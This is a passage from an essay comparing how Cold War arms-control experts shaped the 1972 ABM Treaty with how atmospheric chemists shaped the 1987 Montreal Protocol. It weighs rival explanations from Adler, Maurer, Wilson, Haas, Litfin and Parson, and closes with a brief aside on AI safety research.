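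It seems fairly clear that Soviet leaders believed nobody would win a nuclear war, but did not believe that mutual vulnerability was safe or good. Green and Long's evidence counts against the view that Soviet leaders came to share McNamara's outlook. It counts less against Adler's view, because a government that worries about losing its ability to retaliate, and buys mobile missiles to protect it, is following the arms controllers' reasoning about second-strike capability quite closely.

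According to the BDM interviews, Soviet officers saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos stood close together and were rather poorly protected. They concluded that the missiles must be meant for a first strike, since they would not survive an attack to be used in retaliation. This reasoning closely resembled Schelling's, but the Americans had no plan for an unprovoked attack, so the theory helped these officers misread their opponent.

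It is also unfair to hold Soviet leaders to a standard that American leaders did not meet. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* discusses a book in which Green asks why both powers, "especially the United States", kept competing in the 1970s if large nuclear forces had made competition pointless. Washington never had a steady consensus that the United States had to live with mutual vulnerability, and Nitze and Wohlstetter did not accept that it did.

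### Agreement about what to prevent

Adler calls the resulting arrangement a prudential regime. The partners in such a regime need only agree on what they want to prevent, and can keep competing over everything else, whereas most explanations of cooperation assume that partners share some goals. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid a nuclear war and a costly race in missile defences. The United States could regard the ABM Treaty as a way to keep deterrence stable, while the Soviet Union regarded it as a way to stop a richer rival from building a shield that the Soviets could not match.

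The Soviet Union could sign the treaty and still deploy heavier missiles without acting in bad faith, because it had never promised to share McNamara's views. The treaty's rules were specific enough that each side could check the other's compliance without knowing what it believed. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989, and neither side left the treaty over it.

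A regime that each side follows out of prudence is weaker where its rules are vague, because then it matters what each side thinks the rules are for. In the 1980s the American and Soviet governments both used the term "strategic stability" in talks on reducing long-range weapons, but they meant different things by it. Cameron argues in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) that the treaty they signed in 1991 did not reconcile the two meanings and that the American one prevailed. The shared vocabulary had made negotiation easier, but it also let the stronger side present its aims as neutral.

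The Soviet case suggests that a rival is more likely to adopt a foreign concept if it helps solve a problem the government already has and if someone at home can present it as his own expert judgement. The argument against missile defence helped people who already doubted that Galosh was worth the cost. Millionshchikov and Keldysh could present such ideas as their own judgement because of their standing at the Academy, and an idea's American origin mattered less when a Soviet physicist had checked it.

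The other side also has to be able to accept the concept without sharing the beliefs of the people who thought of it. Soviet leaders could give up nationwide defences without agreeing, or being asked to say, that their citizens ought to be hostages. They also had to be able to change the terms. From 1966 on they insisted that any limit on defences be paired with a limit on offensive weapons, which Foster had not wanted. The announcement of July 1968 covered both, and so did the agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed four years later.

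## How much the experts caused, and whom they served

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler treats the arms controllers' ideas as necessary but not sufficient for the ABM Treaty. We can't observe what the two governments would have done without thinkers like Thomas Schelling, so the practical test is how much of the treaty other causes can explain, and whether anything remains for the ideas to explain.

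Even if officials needed the idea that defending cities provokes more missiles, they might not have needed this particular group of Americans to supply it. Andrei Sakharov and Kirill Novikov, the Foreign Ministry official who kept the file on missile defence, both seem to have worked out most of it on their own. It is therefore more plausible that officials needed the idea than that they needed these Americans.

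### Parity and the price of defences

Perhaps the two countries signed simply because they had become about equally strong. Weber (1990) gives a careful version of this view in *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons*. He thinks the structure of international politics changed in the 1960s, when both superpowers deployed so many weapons, with such advanced delivery systems, that each deterred the other. He agrees with other realists that the discovery of nuclear weapons had not changed it. In his view, mutual deterrence gave the superpowers a role that no other state had, "joint custodianship" of the international system, and this led to the détente of the 1970s.

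Parity in missiles explains the timing of the talks better than the experts' ideas do. Arms control theory was in print by 1961, and American officials began pressing Moscow on missile defence in 1964, but the Soviet government agreed to talks only in 1968, when its missile force was catching up. Soviet leaders had little reason to freeze missile numbers while they were far behind. By 1972 a freeze suited them, since it left them with about 1,600 land-based launchers against just over 1,050 American ones.

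President Johnson also had to consider money, since he was paying for both the Vietnam War and his social programmes. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, he wanted to avoid a race in missile defences but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. A treaty would let him save money and point out that the Soviets were holding back as well.

However, two evenly matched countries could have agreed to let each other defend their cities. Kosygin's remarks in 1967 suggested he favoured this, and Donald Brennan was still arguing for it in 1972. A government can see a nationwide defence as a threat to both sides only if it has some view of how its rival will respond.

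Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, makes a similar point against the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought nuclear weapons were so obviously destructive that they would make any leader cautious. Knopf separates learning what the weapons do from deciding what to do about them. People who agreed about the physical effects have concluded that the weapons must be abolished, that both sides should avoid any incentive to strike first, or that their own side should stay ahead, and parity doesn't determine which of these a leader will believe.

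Soviet records from 1966 to 1968 would be the best evidence for deciding between Weber's account and Adler's. If the leadership took the American argument seriously while its forces were still well behind, the idea had some influence before parity. If the argument appears only after the missile force had caught up, it was probably a justification. The little evidence available is mixed. Gromyko raised missile defence with the Politburo when the Soviet Union was far behind, but the leadership didn't commit to talks for another two years.

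### Protest and the Senate

Knopf has studied three American protest movements: against nuclear testing, against missile defence in the late 1960s, and for a freeze on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. He concludes that protesters can force a government to take up arms control, and sometimes a particular proposal, and can help a treaty through the Senate. But they have little influence on the details once serious negotiations begin. The freeze movement, for example, pushed the Reagan administration into talks earlier than it wanted but never got a freeze.

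The ABM Treaty looks like a partial exception. In March 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, proposed a Safeguard system with a dozen sites. After the tied Senate vote that August, Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites any time soon. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, they then began to favour a strict limit, which would hold the Soviet Union to roughly what Congress would allow the United States. Congress had authorised two sites in the first phase, and in April 1970 the American negotiators proposed one or two bases for each side, or none. The Soviets quickly accepted the idea of a low limit.

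That summer, the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites if they protected missile silos, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon wanted four American bases for every Soviet one. The American delegation later lowered its demand to two for one, and the final treaty allowed two each. So although the protesters took no part in the negotiations, the votes they had influenced largely determined the number the Pentagon was prepared to accept.

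This explanation is hard to separate from Adler's, because arms controllers were among those who testified to the Senate. Residents near the proposed sites had more immediate reasons to object, such as not wanting nuclear warheads near their homes. Many senators were worried about cost or angry about Vietnam. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, treats the fight over Safeguard as an early sign that opposition to the war was turning into a revolt against the military side of containing communism.

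The arms controllers' theory counted against multiple warheads at least as strongly as against missile defences. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution asking both countries to suspend new strategic deployments, but the Air Force still put the first multiple-warhead Minutemen into service that June. These missiles went into existing silos, so the Pentagon didn't need to buy land outside Boston or Chicago, as it did for missile defences. If the theory had been driving policy, both weapons should have run into trouble, but only the missile defences, which were to be built near people's homes, did.

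### Talks as a way of staying ahead

Another explanation for why multiple warheads were not limited is that the United States was ahead in them. Maurer (2022) argues in *Competitive Arms Control* that American leaders used the talks largely to steer nuclear competition towards areas where their country was stronger. The Soviet Union could build large missiles quickly, while the United States was better at guidance, electronics and submarines. A freeze on launchers limited the Soviet advantage but barely affected the American ones.

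In a May 1969 memo, Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". He had been close to the arms controllers for years, and the memo combines their interest in a stable balance with a hope of coming out slightly ahead. Nixon was more sceptical. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, he privately doubted that being open to attack made anyone safer and never used the word "stability" in his speeches on the talks.

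Nixon was also under pressure. By Cameron's account, his foreign policy was in danger of failing by late 1970. He had no way out of Vietnam short of capitulation, and his approach to China was stuck until the following spring. He needed a success, so the White House sped up the arms talks and in May 1971 announced a framework for a treaty on defences and some limits on offensive weapons. A few weeks before he signed the agreements, Nixon complained that no president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn. But when he came home, he told Congress that the agreements had reduced fear by reducing its causes, a simplified version of Schelling's argument.

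The details of the ABM Treaty fit this account well. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, and others who cared most about stability had argued for banning missile defences altogether. A total ban would also have stopped testing, making cheating much harder to hide. Laird and Packard wanted to keep a site for experience and test ranges for the future, even if that made Soviet cheating harder to detect. The treaty allowed both, along with research that stopped short of testing the forbidden types. Officials in the Pentagon and on Kissinger's staff insisted on a clause allowing either country to withdraw, which Smith's side and the Soviets thought unnecessary.

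Maurer sees a bargain between people with different time horizons. Those who thought missile defences were inherently dangerous got firm limits at once, while those who expected American technology to improve got a pause in Soviet deployment and a way to withdraw when conditions changed.

This account explains less well why the bargain concerned defences at all. Laird thought missile defence was an American strength, so if he were simply pursuing advantage, he should have protected it from any treaty. He gave it up for the time being because Congress had turned against it, partly on the advice of scientists. Smith and the Secretary of State, William Rogers, had also been promoting a ban before Laird needed one, so the Pentagon could adopt their position instead of having to invent its own.

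Private papers are the best evidence here, since politicians may use a theory in public to justify what they want for other reasons. Officials who mainly wanted stability should not have changed their demands with the vote count in the Senate, but Laird and Packard did. By the end they were proposing thousands of short-range interceptors around American silos while the Soviets could defend only Moscow, a proposal even Nixon thought was impossible to negotiate. Smith's position hardly changed. Adler's account describes Smith well and Maurer's describes Laird well, and it took both men's supporters to get 88 votes in the Senate.

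Cameron thinks both governments also used arms control to contain broader threats to their dominance, including the unsettled future of Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries and discontent among their own allies and citizens. This motive accounts for the test ban and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the theory of surprise attack does little to explain. It also explains why the United States kept improving its weapons while it negotiated. American leaders worried that if allies saw the Soviet Union catch up, they would stop trusting the American promise to defend them and perhaps build their own bombs.

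### More warheads under the treaty

The Interim Agreement counted only launchers, so an American submarine with 16 launch tubes counted the same whether it carried Polaris missiles or their replacement, Poseidon. It could attack 16 separate targets with Polaris and around 160 with Poseidon, which typically carried about ten independently aimed warheads per missile.

The long-range warhead totals here are approximate because they depend on how many weapons the bombers are assumed to have carried. The deployment dates and the 1980 shares, which were American estimates, come from *Negotiating Primacy*.

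| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range warheads, 1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |
| Long-range warheads, 1985 | about 11,000 | about 9,500 |
| First land-based missile with independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1974 |
| First submarine missile with independently aimed warheads | 1971 | 1979 |
| Share of warheads on land-based missiles, 1980 | 24% | 75% |
| Share of warheads on submarines, 1980 | 50% | 20% |

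The combined total rose from about 8,000 to about 20,000 in thirteen years. Counting shorter-range weapons, the two countries together had more than 60,000 warheads by the mid-1980s.

The growth in warheads after 1972 counts against the arms controllers' prediction that limits on defences would slow the build-up of offensive weapons. American officials had justified putting multiple warheads on each missile partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. After 1972 the Soviet Union had no large missile defence, but the United States kept deploying the warheads and the Soviet Union followed. The totals might have been higher if both sides had also been building defences, but the race clearly had causes other than missile defence.

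The balance also became less stable in the arms controllers' sense. Schelling pointed out that the Interim Agreement had added to the instability by capping launchers, which are the targets in a first strike. The danger was greater for the Soviet Union, which kept three-quarters of its warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in fixed silos, while most American warheads were on submarines or bombers.

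The treaty did limit defences, and neither country ever had more than 100 working interceptors under it. But the people who welcomed it as the beginning of the end of the arms race were wrong.

### Wilson's charge

Benjamin Wilson thinks the account so far, in which the arms controllers seem to have had a good idea and limited power, is far too kind to them. The subtitle of his book, *Strange Stability* (Wilson 2025), describes Cold War scientists as "serving the military-industrial complex". In the book, he attacks what he calls the myth of technocratic restraint, the belief that independent scientists held the weapons builders back.

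Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that the scientists who advised presidents and warned the public also represented weapons contractors and other military institutions. He calls them "R&D elites" because they always wanted more research and development.

This helps explain why a scientist who opposed building a weapon could still support studying it, and could argue that only more research would show whether it worked or what the Soviets might do. Research kept the laboratories busy whatever the government decided about deployment. Publishers Weekly's 2025 review of *Strange Stability* describes the scientists' objections to government policy as technical, and as tending to show why their own research needed money.

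The theory of stability could justify almost any of this work. According to Wilson, strategists used it flexibly, and sometimes inconsistently, to defend what they already wanted. For example, a more accurate missile might be destabilising if it threatened silos, but someone could still defend research on it as insurance against a Soviet surprise.

He also thinks the arms controllers narrowed the debate by dismissing disarmament, shifting it from whether to get rid of weapons to which ones to choose. Some of them were openly hostile to people who objected to weapons work. Publishers Weekly quotes one who told a student protester in 1974, "I don't think finding ways of killing people is necessarily bad for society."

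CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, an announcement of a talk Wilson gave as a doctoral student, describes a rival meaning of "stability" that Jerome Wiesner put forward within the arms control community in the late 1950s. Wiesner, who had trained as a control systems engineer, wanted to stabilise the arms race itself through comprehensive agreements that would keep correcting it over many years, somewhat as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. The strategists meant the stability of deterrence between two armed countries, and their meaning won. That supports Wilson's view that the concept was a choice and that the choice favoured keeping the weapons.

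Benjamin Wilson's most provocative example is the article that Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published in *Scientific American* in March 1968. His Harvard University faculty page lists a public essay on how the two men served Sentinel, the missile defence system they are famous for opposing. Bethe had advised Avco, a company that made the cones that protect warheads as they re-enter the atmosphere. Garwin worked for IBM and advised the Pentagon. Their article explained how an attacker could defeat Sentinel with decoys, clouds of fine wire that confuse radar, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that blind it.

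The article can fit Wilson's thesis. A list of ways to beat a defence also gives its designers problems to work on and missile makers devices to develop. Bethe and Garwin argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat Sentinel and any other system anyone had thought of so far, which doesn't rule out that a system nobody had thought of yet could work.

Bethe and Garwin's article is unlikely to have helped Sentinel. It gave the system's opponents a detailed technical case from two men with inside knowledge, a few months before the protests began. The Army lost its sites near the cities, and by 1972 a treaty had ruled out the nationwide system the Army wanted. At most, Bethe and Garwin served missile defence research, and even that connection depends more on what the article did not rule out than on what it recommended.

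Wilson's claim that these scientists always wanted more research also seems too strong. Wiesner and Herbert York argued in their 1964 article for ending underground nuclear tests, which would have taken away one of the weapons laboratories' main tools. Bethe also supported a test ban, while Edward Teller, who had similar ties to the laboratories, fought it, so those ties can't have decided everything. Smith's side in the ABM negotiations wanted to ban testing as well as deployment, although Smith was a lawyer and had no laboratory to protect.

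The treaty's text does fit Wilson's account, though, because it restricted deployment far more than research. Maurer attributes this to Pentagon officials who wanted to keep an American advantage, and the records of the negotiations support him. Wilson's explanation would need evidence that scientists with contracts also pressed for the freedom to continue research, or at least didn't oppose it when their colleagues did.

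On the jacket of Wilson's *Strange Stability*, the historian Alex Wellerstein calls it perhaps the first truly historical account of what liberal defence scientists did in the arms race, and says that the defence complex effectively co-opted them. Publishers choose endorsements that are favourable, so this one doesn't show whether specialists will accept the argument. An older history, *Containing science*, describes some of the same people differently. It says that Bethe, Wiesner and George Kistiakowsky worked inside the government to restrain the arms race, while others, such as the chemist Linus Pauling, appealed to the public.

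These two pictures are more compatible than they look. Wilson himself says that the scientists ended up serving forces they claimed to control, sometimes without realising it. Someone can sincerely oppose a weapon, have some success against it, and still make the system that produces weapons look more reasonable than it is. It is hard to know what would have happened without such people. Wilson's alternative is disarmament, but in the debates where the arms controllers had most influence, most of the other participants wanted thousands more missiles.

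### The missile gap

The experts' record of raising alarms supports Wilson better than their record of opposing missile defence. When the Gaither Committee warned Eisenhower about the bombers in November 1957, it thought that by 1959 the Soviet Union might have enough intercontinental missiles to destroy them. It recommended increasing the planned number of American intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. William Foster and Jerome Wiesner, both later important in arms control, helped direct the study, and Paul Nitze helped write it.

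Over the next few years, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of these missiles. Khrushchev encouraged these predictions by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that Eisenhower had let a "missile gap" open up.

The missile gap favoured the United States. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the official estimate was between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that the photographs had shown only four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. He realised that the years from 1959 to 1962 had been the Soviet Union's only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States in a surprise attack, and that Khrushchev had not taken it. This discovery undermined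 both Ellsberg and his colleagues' count of Soviet missiles and much of what they had assumed about Soviet aims.

The false alarm doesn't refute Schelling's theory, and dispersing the bombers was still a sensible precaution. But the same theory should have made the experts cautious about adding hundreds of missiles when the evidence was so poor.

The correction also had less effect than the alarm. The Kennedy administration knew by the autumn of 1961 that the United States was far ahead, but it still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union began its own large build-up in the 1960s, after years in which American forces had grown much faster than its own. Humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis probably contributed too, so it would be unfair to blame the Gaither Committee for the whole build-up, but experts who worried about mutual fear had helped create some of that fear.

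### Agenda and vocabulary

The arms controllers' clearest achievement was getting missile defence onto the agenda. In 1960 few politicians would have thought of a city's missile defences as something to negotiate away. By 1969 both governments had studied the idea and had officials who could explain it. Without the experts' argument, parity and the cost of the arms race might still have led to some agreement, perhaps a simple freeze on missiles. In Adler's place, I would be surprised if that agreement had been a permanent treaty against defending one's own country.

 

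The idea seems to have been necessary for this kind of treaty, but some sort of agreement seems to have been possible without it. The treaty also depended on people who didn't believe in the idea.

The vocabulary of strategic stability spread further than the policy of accepting mutual vulnerability. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, until the mid-1970s the Americans who described the aim of the talks as strategic stability were the ones who accepted mutual vulnerability. Laird avoided the term. Then officials who wanted an American advantage began using it to argue their case. In 1974 they were warning that the large Soviet missiles, which could carry many warheads, would be "destabilizing". Nitze soon published "Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente" in *Foreign Affairs*. The article concentrated on the danger to American silos.

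By the end of the decade, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, was defending the MX, a new missile that could threaten Soviet silos, as "conducive to stability". He argued that its launchers would be hard to destroy and that the Soviets would have to spend money protecting their silos instead of on something worse. The Reagan administration later described its missile defence programme as stabilising too, which reversed the original argument.

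The experts had much less influence over how many weapons each country built. Budgets, the armed services, Congress and worries about allies mattered more. Even the limit on defences lasted only as long as enough people found it useful. By the late 1990s many American conservatives thought that interceptors were ready for serious testing and that smaller hostile states were a reason to build some. Russia refused to change the treaty to allow this, and in December 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave under the withdrawal clause that the Pentagon and Kissinger's staff had insisted on thirty years earlier.

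## How the ozone chemists differed

The ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, is still in force, and they have tightened it several times. The chemists behind it agreed on more than the arms controllers had, but on less than people usually assume when they cite the protocol as an example of governments acting on scientific agreement. Some of the chemists' advantages also had little to do with agreement.

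### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living things. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam because they react with almost nothing near the ground. Rain doesn't wash them out of the air, and sunlight in the lower atmosphere doesn't break them up.

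In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what must eventually happen to these gases.

1. Winds mix the CFCs through the lower atmosphere and slowly carry them into the stratosphere. A molecule may last 40 to 150 years.
2. Above about 25 kilometres, the molecule meets strong ultraviolet light, which splits off a chlorine atom (Cl).
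3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and loses its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then react with another ozone molecule. In his review *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, Rowland (2006) says that chains of this kind can remove many thousands of ozone molecules before something interrupts them. The atmospheric scientist Ralph Cicerone, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, shows why a trace of pollution matters. If a cycle repeats 10,000 times, a substance present at one part per billion can control another at ten parts per million.

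The cycle stops when the chlorine forms a less reactive compound. A chlorine atom may take hydrogen from methane and become hydrogen chloride, or chlorine monoxide may combine with nitrogen dioxide to make chlorine nitrate. But other reactions release the chlorine again. The amount of ozone lost depends on how quickly chlorine enters and leaves these compounds, and chemists had great trouble measuring those rates.

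### Ten years of changing forecasts

Molina and Rowland had calculated that CFCs would deplete ozone, but no one had yet observed a loss. Over the next decade the US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly asked panels to estimate how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed at about their current level.

| Assessment | Eventual loss of total ozone |
|---|---|
| Academy, 1976 | about 7% (range 2–20%) |
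| Academy, 1979 | 16.5% |
| Academy, 1982 | 5–9% |
| Academy, 1984 | 2–4% |
| International assessment, 1985 | 5–9% |

The 1976 range comes from Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported the 1979 doubling, along with the conclusion of a British government report that such estimates meant little. NASA's estimate at the time was 15 to 18 per cent, and according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980), NASA gave a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lay between 7.5 and 29.8 per cent. Within five years the Academy's best estimate was well below that range, so the chemists had been wrong about both the ozone and the size of their own uncertainty.

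These swings came mostly from new laboratory measurements. In *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the 1985 assessment, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues trace much of the change to hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of water. Hydroxyl releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride, but it also locks up nitrogen dioxide, which destroys ozone in a separate cycle. When new measurements raised the estimated amount of hydroxyl, the forecast damage rose for CFCs and fell for high-flying aircraft, whose exhaust contains nitrogen oxides. The forecast ozone loss from CFCs in one model, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, went from 5 per cent in 1981 to 4 per cent in 1984 and 7 per cent in 1985.

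The modellers disagreed much less about the upper stratosphere, where the chemistry is simpler. Johnston and colleagues compared models from six groups, including one at DuPont, the largest CFC producer. With CFC emissions at their 1980 level, four models that left out temperature changes put the eventual ozone loss at 40 kilometres between 62 and 64 per cent. The modellers had more difficulty lower down, where most of the ozone is and where winds and stored chlorine matter more. In 1982 Cicerone had already written that nobody seriously doubted there would be heavy ozone loss at 40 kilometres, but that extra ozone lower down might make up for much of it. His paper was an appendix to *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), a report by the Academy's National Research Council. He thought the hypothesis had survived seven years of re-examination, although estimates of the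 total loss had changed.

The forecasts also depended on how much CFC people would use and what else they would emit. In one case that Johnston and colleagues examined, chlorine rose to about six times its natural level, methane and carbon dioxide doubled, and nitrous oxide rose by a fifth. Estimates for this case ranged from a 0.2 per cent gain in total ozone to a 5.2 per cent loss. Politicians could have cited figures from this range to support either waiting or acting.

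### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third in about ten years. According to a history by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), instruments at Syowa, a Japanese station, had measured unusually low ozone in October 1982, but scientists recognised its significance only later.

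No model had predicted the ozone hole. The models covered reactions between gases, and Molina and Rowland had acknowledged in 1974 that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. Johnston and colleagues mentioned that chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride reacted very slowly as gases but quickly on the walls of laboratory equipment. They called such reactions potentially important but unproven, which turned out to be close to the correct explanation for the hole. The Antarctic winter is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. The two compounds, which store chlorine, react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, and sunlight splits the gas into atoms in spring.

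In 1986 chlorine from CFCs was one of several explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists thought that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others blamed nitrogen oxides produced during a period of high solar activity. In August and September 1987 a NASA-led team based in Punta Arenas, Chile, flew aircraft into the hole, including the ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane. The ER-2's instruments found that chlorine monoxide rose steeply where ozone fell. The wind theory gave no reason to expect this pattern, and the low levels of nitrogen oxides counted against the solar theory.

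Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, while the flights were still going on. The team released its preliminary findings two weeks later. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had rechecked the ground and satellite records, reported that ozone had also declined over the northern middle latitudes, by 1.7 to 3 per cent from 1969 to 1986. Later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

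### Haas's account of the treaty

The 1987 agreement required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of three halons, related gases used to fight fires. Governments also agreed to review these limits regularly. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that Ronald Reagan was the first head of state to endorse the treaty and that senators ratified it unanimously.

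Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives much of the credit for the CFC controls to an international epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. Its members collected evidence, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both work out what to do. Haas thinks the community affected the timing and strictness of the controls. Its members persuaded individuals in some cases and took over a government's decision-making channels in others.

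In his introduction to the same journal issue, Haas credits expert communities with framing the debate over both nuclear arms control and ozone. He says the contributors also trace the experts' role in identifying specific policies on whaling and ozone, but he does not include arms control in that group. This fits the history of the ABM Treaty, whose details were shaped more by Congress than by the experts.

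The influence of Haas's community is harder to judge because some of its members made the decisions. A chart of the members, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Molina, Rowland, Cicerone and Farman, but also Robert Watson of NASA and two senior State Department officials, one of them Benedick. If Benedick, the chief negotiator, counts as a member, the community influenced the negotiations almost by definition. The arms controllers who worked for McNamara raise the same problem.

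### What Litfin and Parson corrected

The political scientist Karen Litfin tested Haas's theory on the ozone case in *Ozone Discourses* and found that her evidence didn't fit it (reviewed by Edward Parson, 1997, in *International Environmental Negotiations*). She found that the scientists had not fully agreed, and that what they knew could support several policies. Turning the chemistry into advice also required assumptions about future CFC sales.

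She therefore focuses on 1986, when participants in the debate began asking what would happen if CFC production kept growing for decades. Until then, the standard calculation had assumed constant emissions. The 1985 assessment shows why that assumption mattered. Johnston and colleagues describe a study that ran a model 329 times, randomly varying the reaction rates within their margins of error. With emissions constant at the 1985 level, the average ozone loss was 6.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so results close to zero were quite likely. With emissions 3.5 times as high, the average loss was 31 per cent, plus or minus 17 points. Emissions growing at 3 per cent a year would reach that level in a little over 40 years.

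The second forecast is much less precise, but it makes a better case for action because even a fairly lucky outcome is bad. The chemists didn't have to agree on reaction rates for the new question to change the debate. But somebody had to choose that question, because it didn't follow from the chemistry.

Litfin gives much of the credit for such choices to "knowledge brokers", technically skilled officials, often fairly junior, who interpreted the science for negotiators. They selected and arranged it in ways that served political ends. Haas's scientists, by contrast, persuade officials by explaining how the world works. The same person might do both, and Watson probably did.

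The Antarctic hole complicates both accounts. The negotiators said they were leaving it out of their discussions because nobody had yet reliably tied it to CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency likewise assumed the hole had nothing to do with CFCs when it proposed rules to carry out the treaty. Litfin thinks the hole still mattered, because it made the pessimistic reading of the evidence easier to accept. This is plausible, but it would be hard to prove from what the negotiators said, and Parson notes that Litfin's method doesn't allow her to test rival explanations.

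Parson's own work puts more weight on how experts present what they know. His later book *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the treaty, gives formal expert assessments a large part. In the early 1980s each side could pick the national report it liked best. The 1985 assessment, which the WMO and NASA organised with several other bodies, made this harder by running the competing models on the same assumptions and comparing the results. The modellers still disagreed, but governments could now see how much and why. The arms controllers never had anything like this. The nearest equivalent was the Operations Research Society's inquiry into the Safeguard debate, which one side requested and the other refused to join.

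Parson's review also covers an explanation by Patrick Szell, a British government lawyer who took part in the talks. Szell thought that campaigners for strong controls pushed for quick decisions whenever public concern was high, and that governments found these decisions hard to reverse once concern had faded. The most opponents could ask for was the status quo, while supporters could demand a great deal, compromise, and still get tighter limits. These tactics would have worked much the same way if the chemists had been less sure.

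The availability of substitutes also mattered. Pielke's *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* reports that DuPont had identified a replacement for one of its main refrigerants by 1976 and patented a way to make it by 1980. The replacements cost more, so no company wanted to switch while its competitors kept selling CFCs. DuPont cut back its research in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. Pielke quotes Litfin as saying that "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation", although Litfin also thought there could be no substitutes without regulation. Once controls were coming, the head of DuPont's CFC division saw "an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there", measured by weight. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) argues that ozone depletion was better suited to a technological solution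 than most environmental problems, which gave companies a central role.

### Where the popular picture misleads

Pielke, a political scientist, was criticising a guide for American judges that presents the ozone story as discovery, then consensus, then treaty. He is right about the order of events. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before the Academy more than doubled its estimate. Governments signed the Vienna Convention, which the Montreal Protocol builds on, in March 1985, two months before the British paper on the hole. In the Protocol, they agreed to halve CFC use before anyone had shown what caused the hole or that ozone was declining worldwide.

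But Pielke exaggerates when he says there was little consensus on the effects of CFCs before 1985. Chemists agreed on the cycle and its effect at 40 kilometres, though they disagreed about how much total ozone would be lost and how soon. The falling forecasts also seem to have had some effect on policy. After the ban on spray cans, the American government did little about other uses of CFCs, and by the late 1980s, according to the environmental group NRDC, world production was growing by 5 to 10 per cent a year.

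The popular picture fits the later history better. Governments had adopted a partial measure while the science was still uncertain, and they agreed to a full ban after the flights and the trends panel provided proof. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

### What the chemists had that the arms controllers lacked

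Measurement could settle some of the chemists' most important disputes. The rival explanations of the ozone hole predicted different instrument readings there, and a few weeks of research flights ruled out most of them. Rathjens and Wohlstetter had no comparable way to measure how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack. Adler called nuclear strategy "imaginary" for this reason. AI safety researchers can at least test the systems that already exist.

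However, Parson says it took ten years to establish that ozone was declining worldwide. He uses this to argue against a proposal for treaties whose limits take effect automatically once scientists observe some agreed sign of damage. A country that wants to avoid its obligations can usually find an expert to say that the sign hasn't appeared yet.

The chemists' theory also didn't depend on what anyone believed. The chemists needed foreign governments to cut emissions, but chlorine destroys ozone at the same rate whether or not a government accepts the theory or acts on it. Their forecasts did depend on human behaviour, because they required a guess about future CFC sales, but chemists could vary that guess without changing the reaction rates. The arms controllers couldn't separate human behaviour from their theory in this way, because Soviet fears were part of what it described.

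The Montreal Protocol could name the products that damaged the ozone layer. It listed eight substances, made by a fairly small number of companies, and DuPont alone had about a quarter of the world CFC market. Refrigerators could also work with other gases. In arms control, the ABM Treaty came closest to naming what it restricted this clearly, because large radars and interceptor sites are easy to identify and count. But multiple warheads are hidden inside a missile's nose, and governments had no harmless substitute for missiles. The closest was a missile that could survive an attack, which threatened cities just as much.

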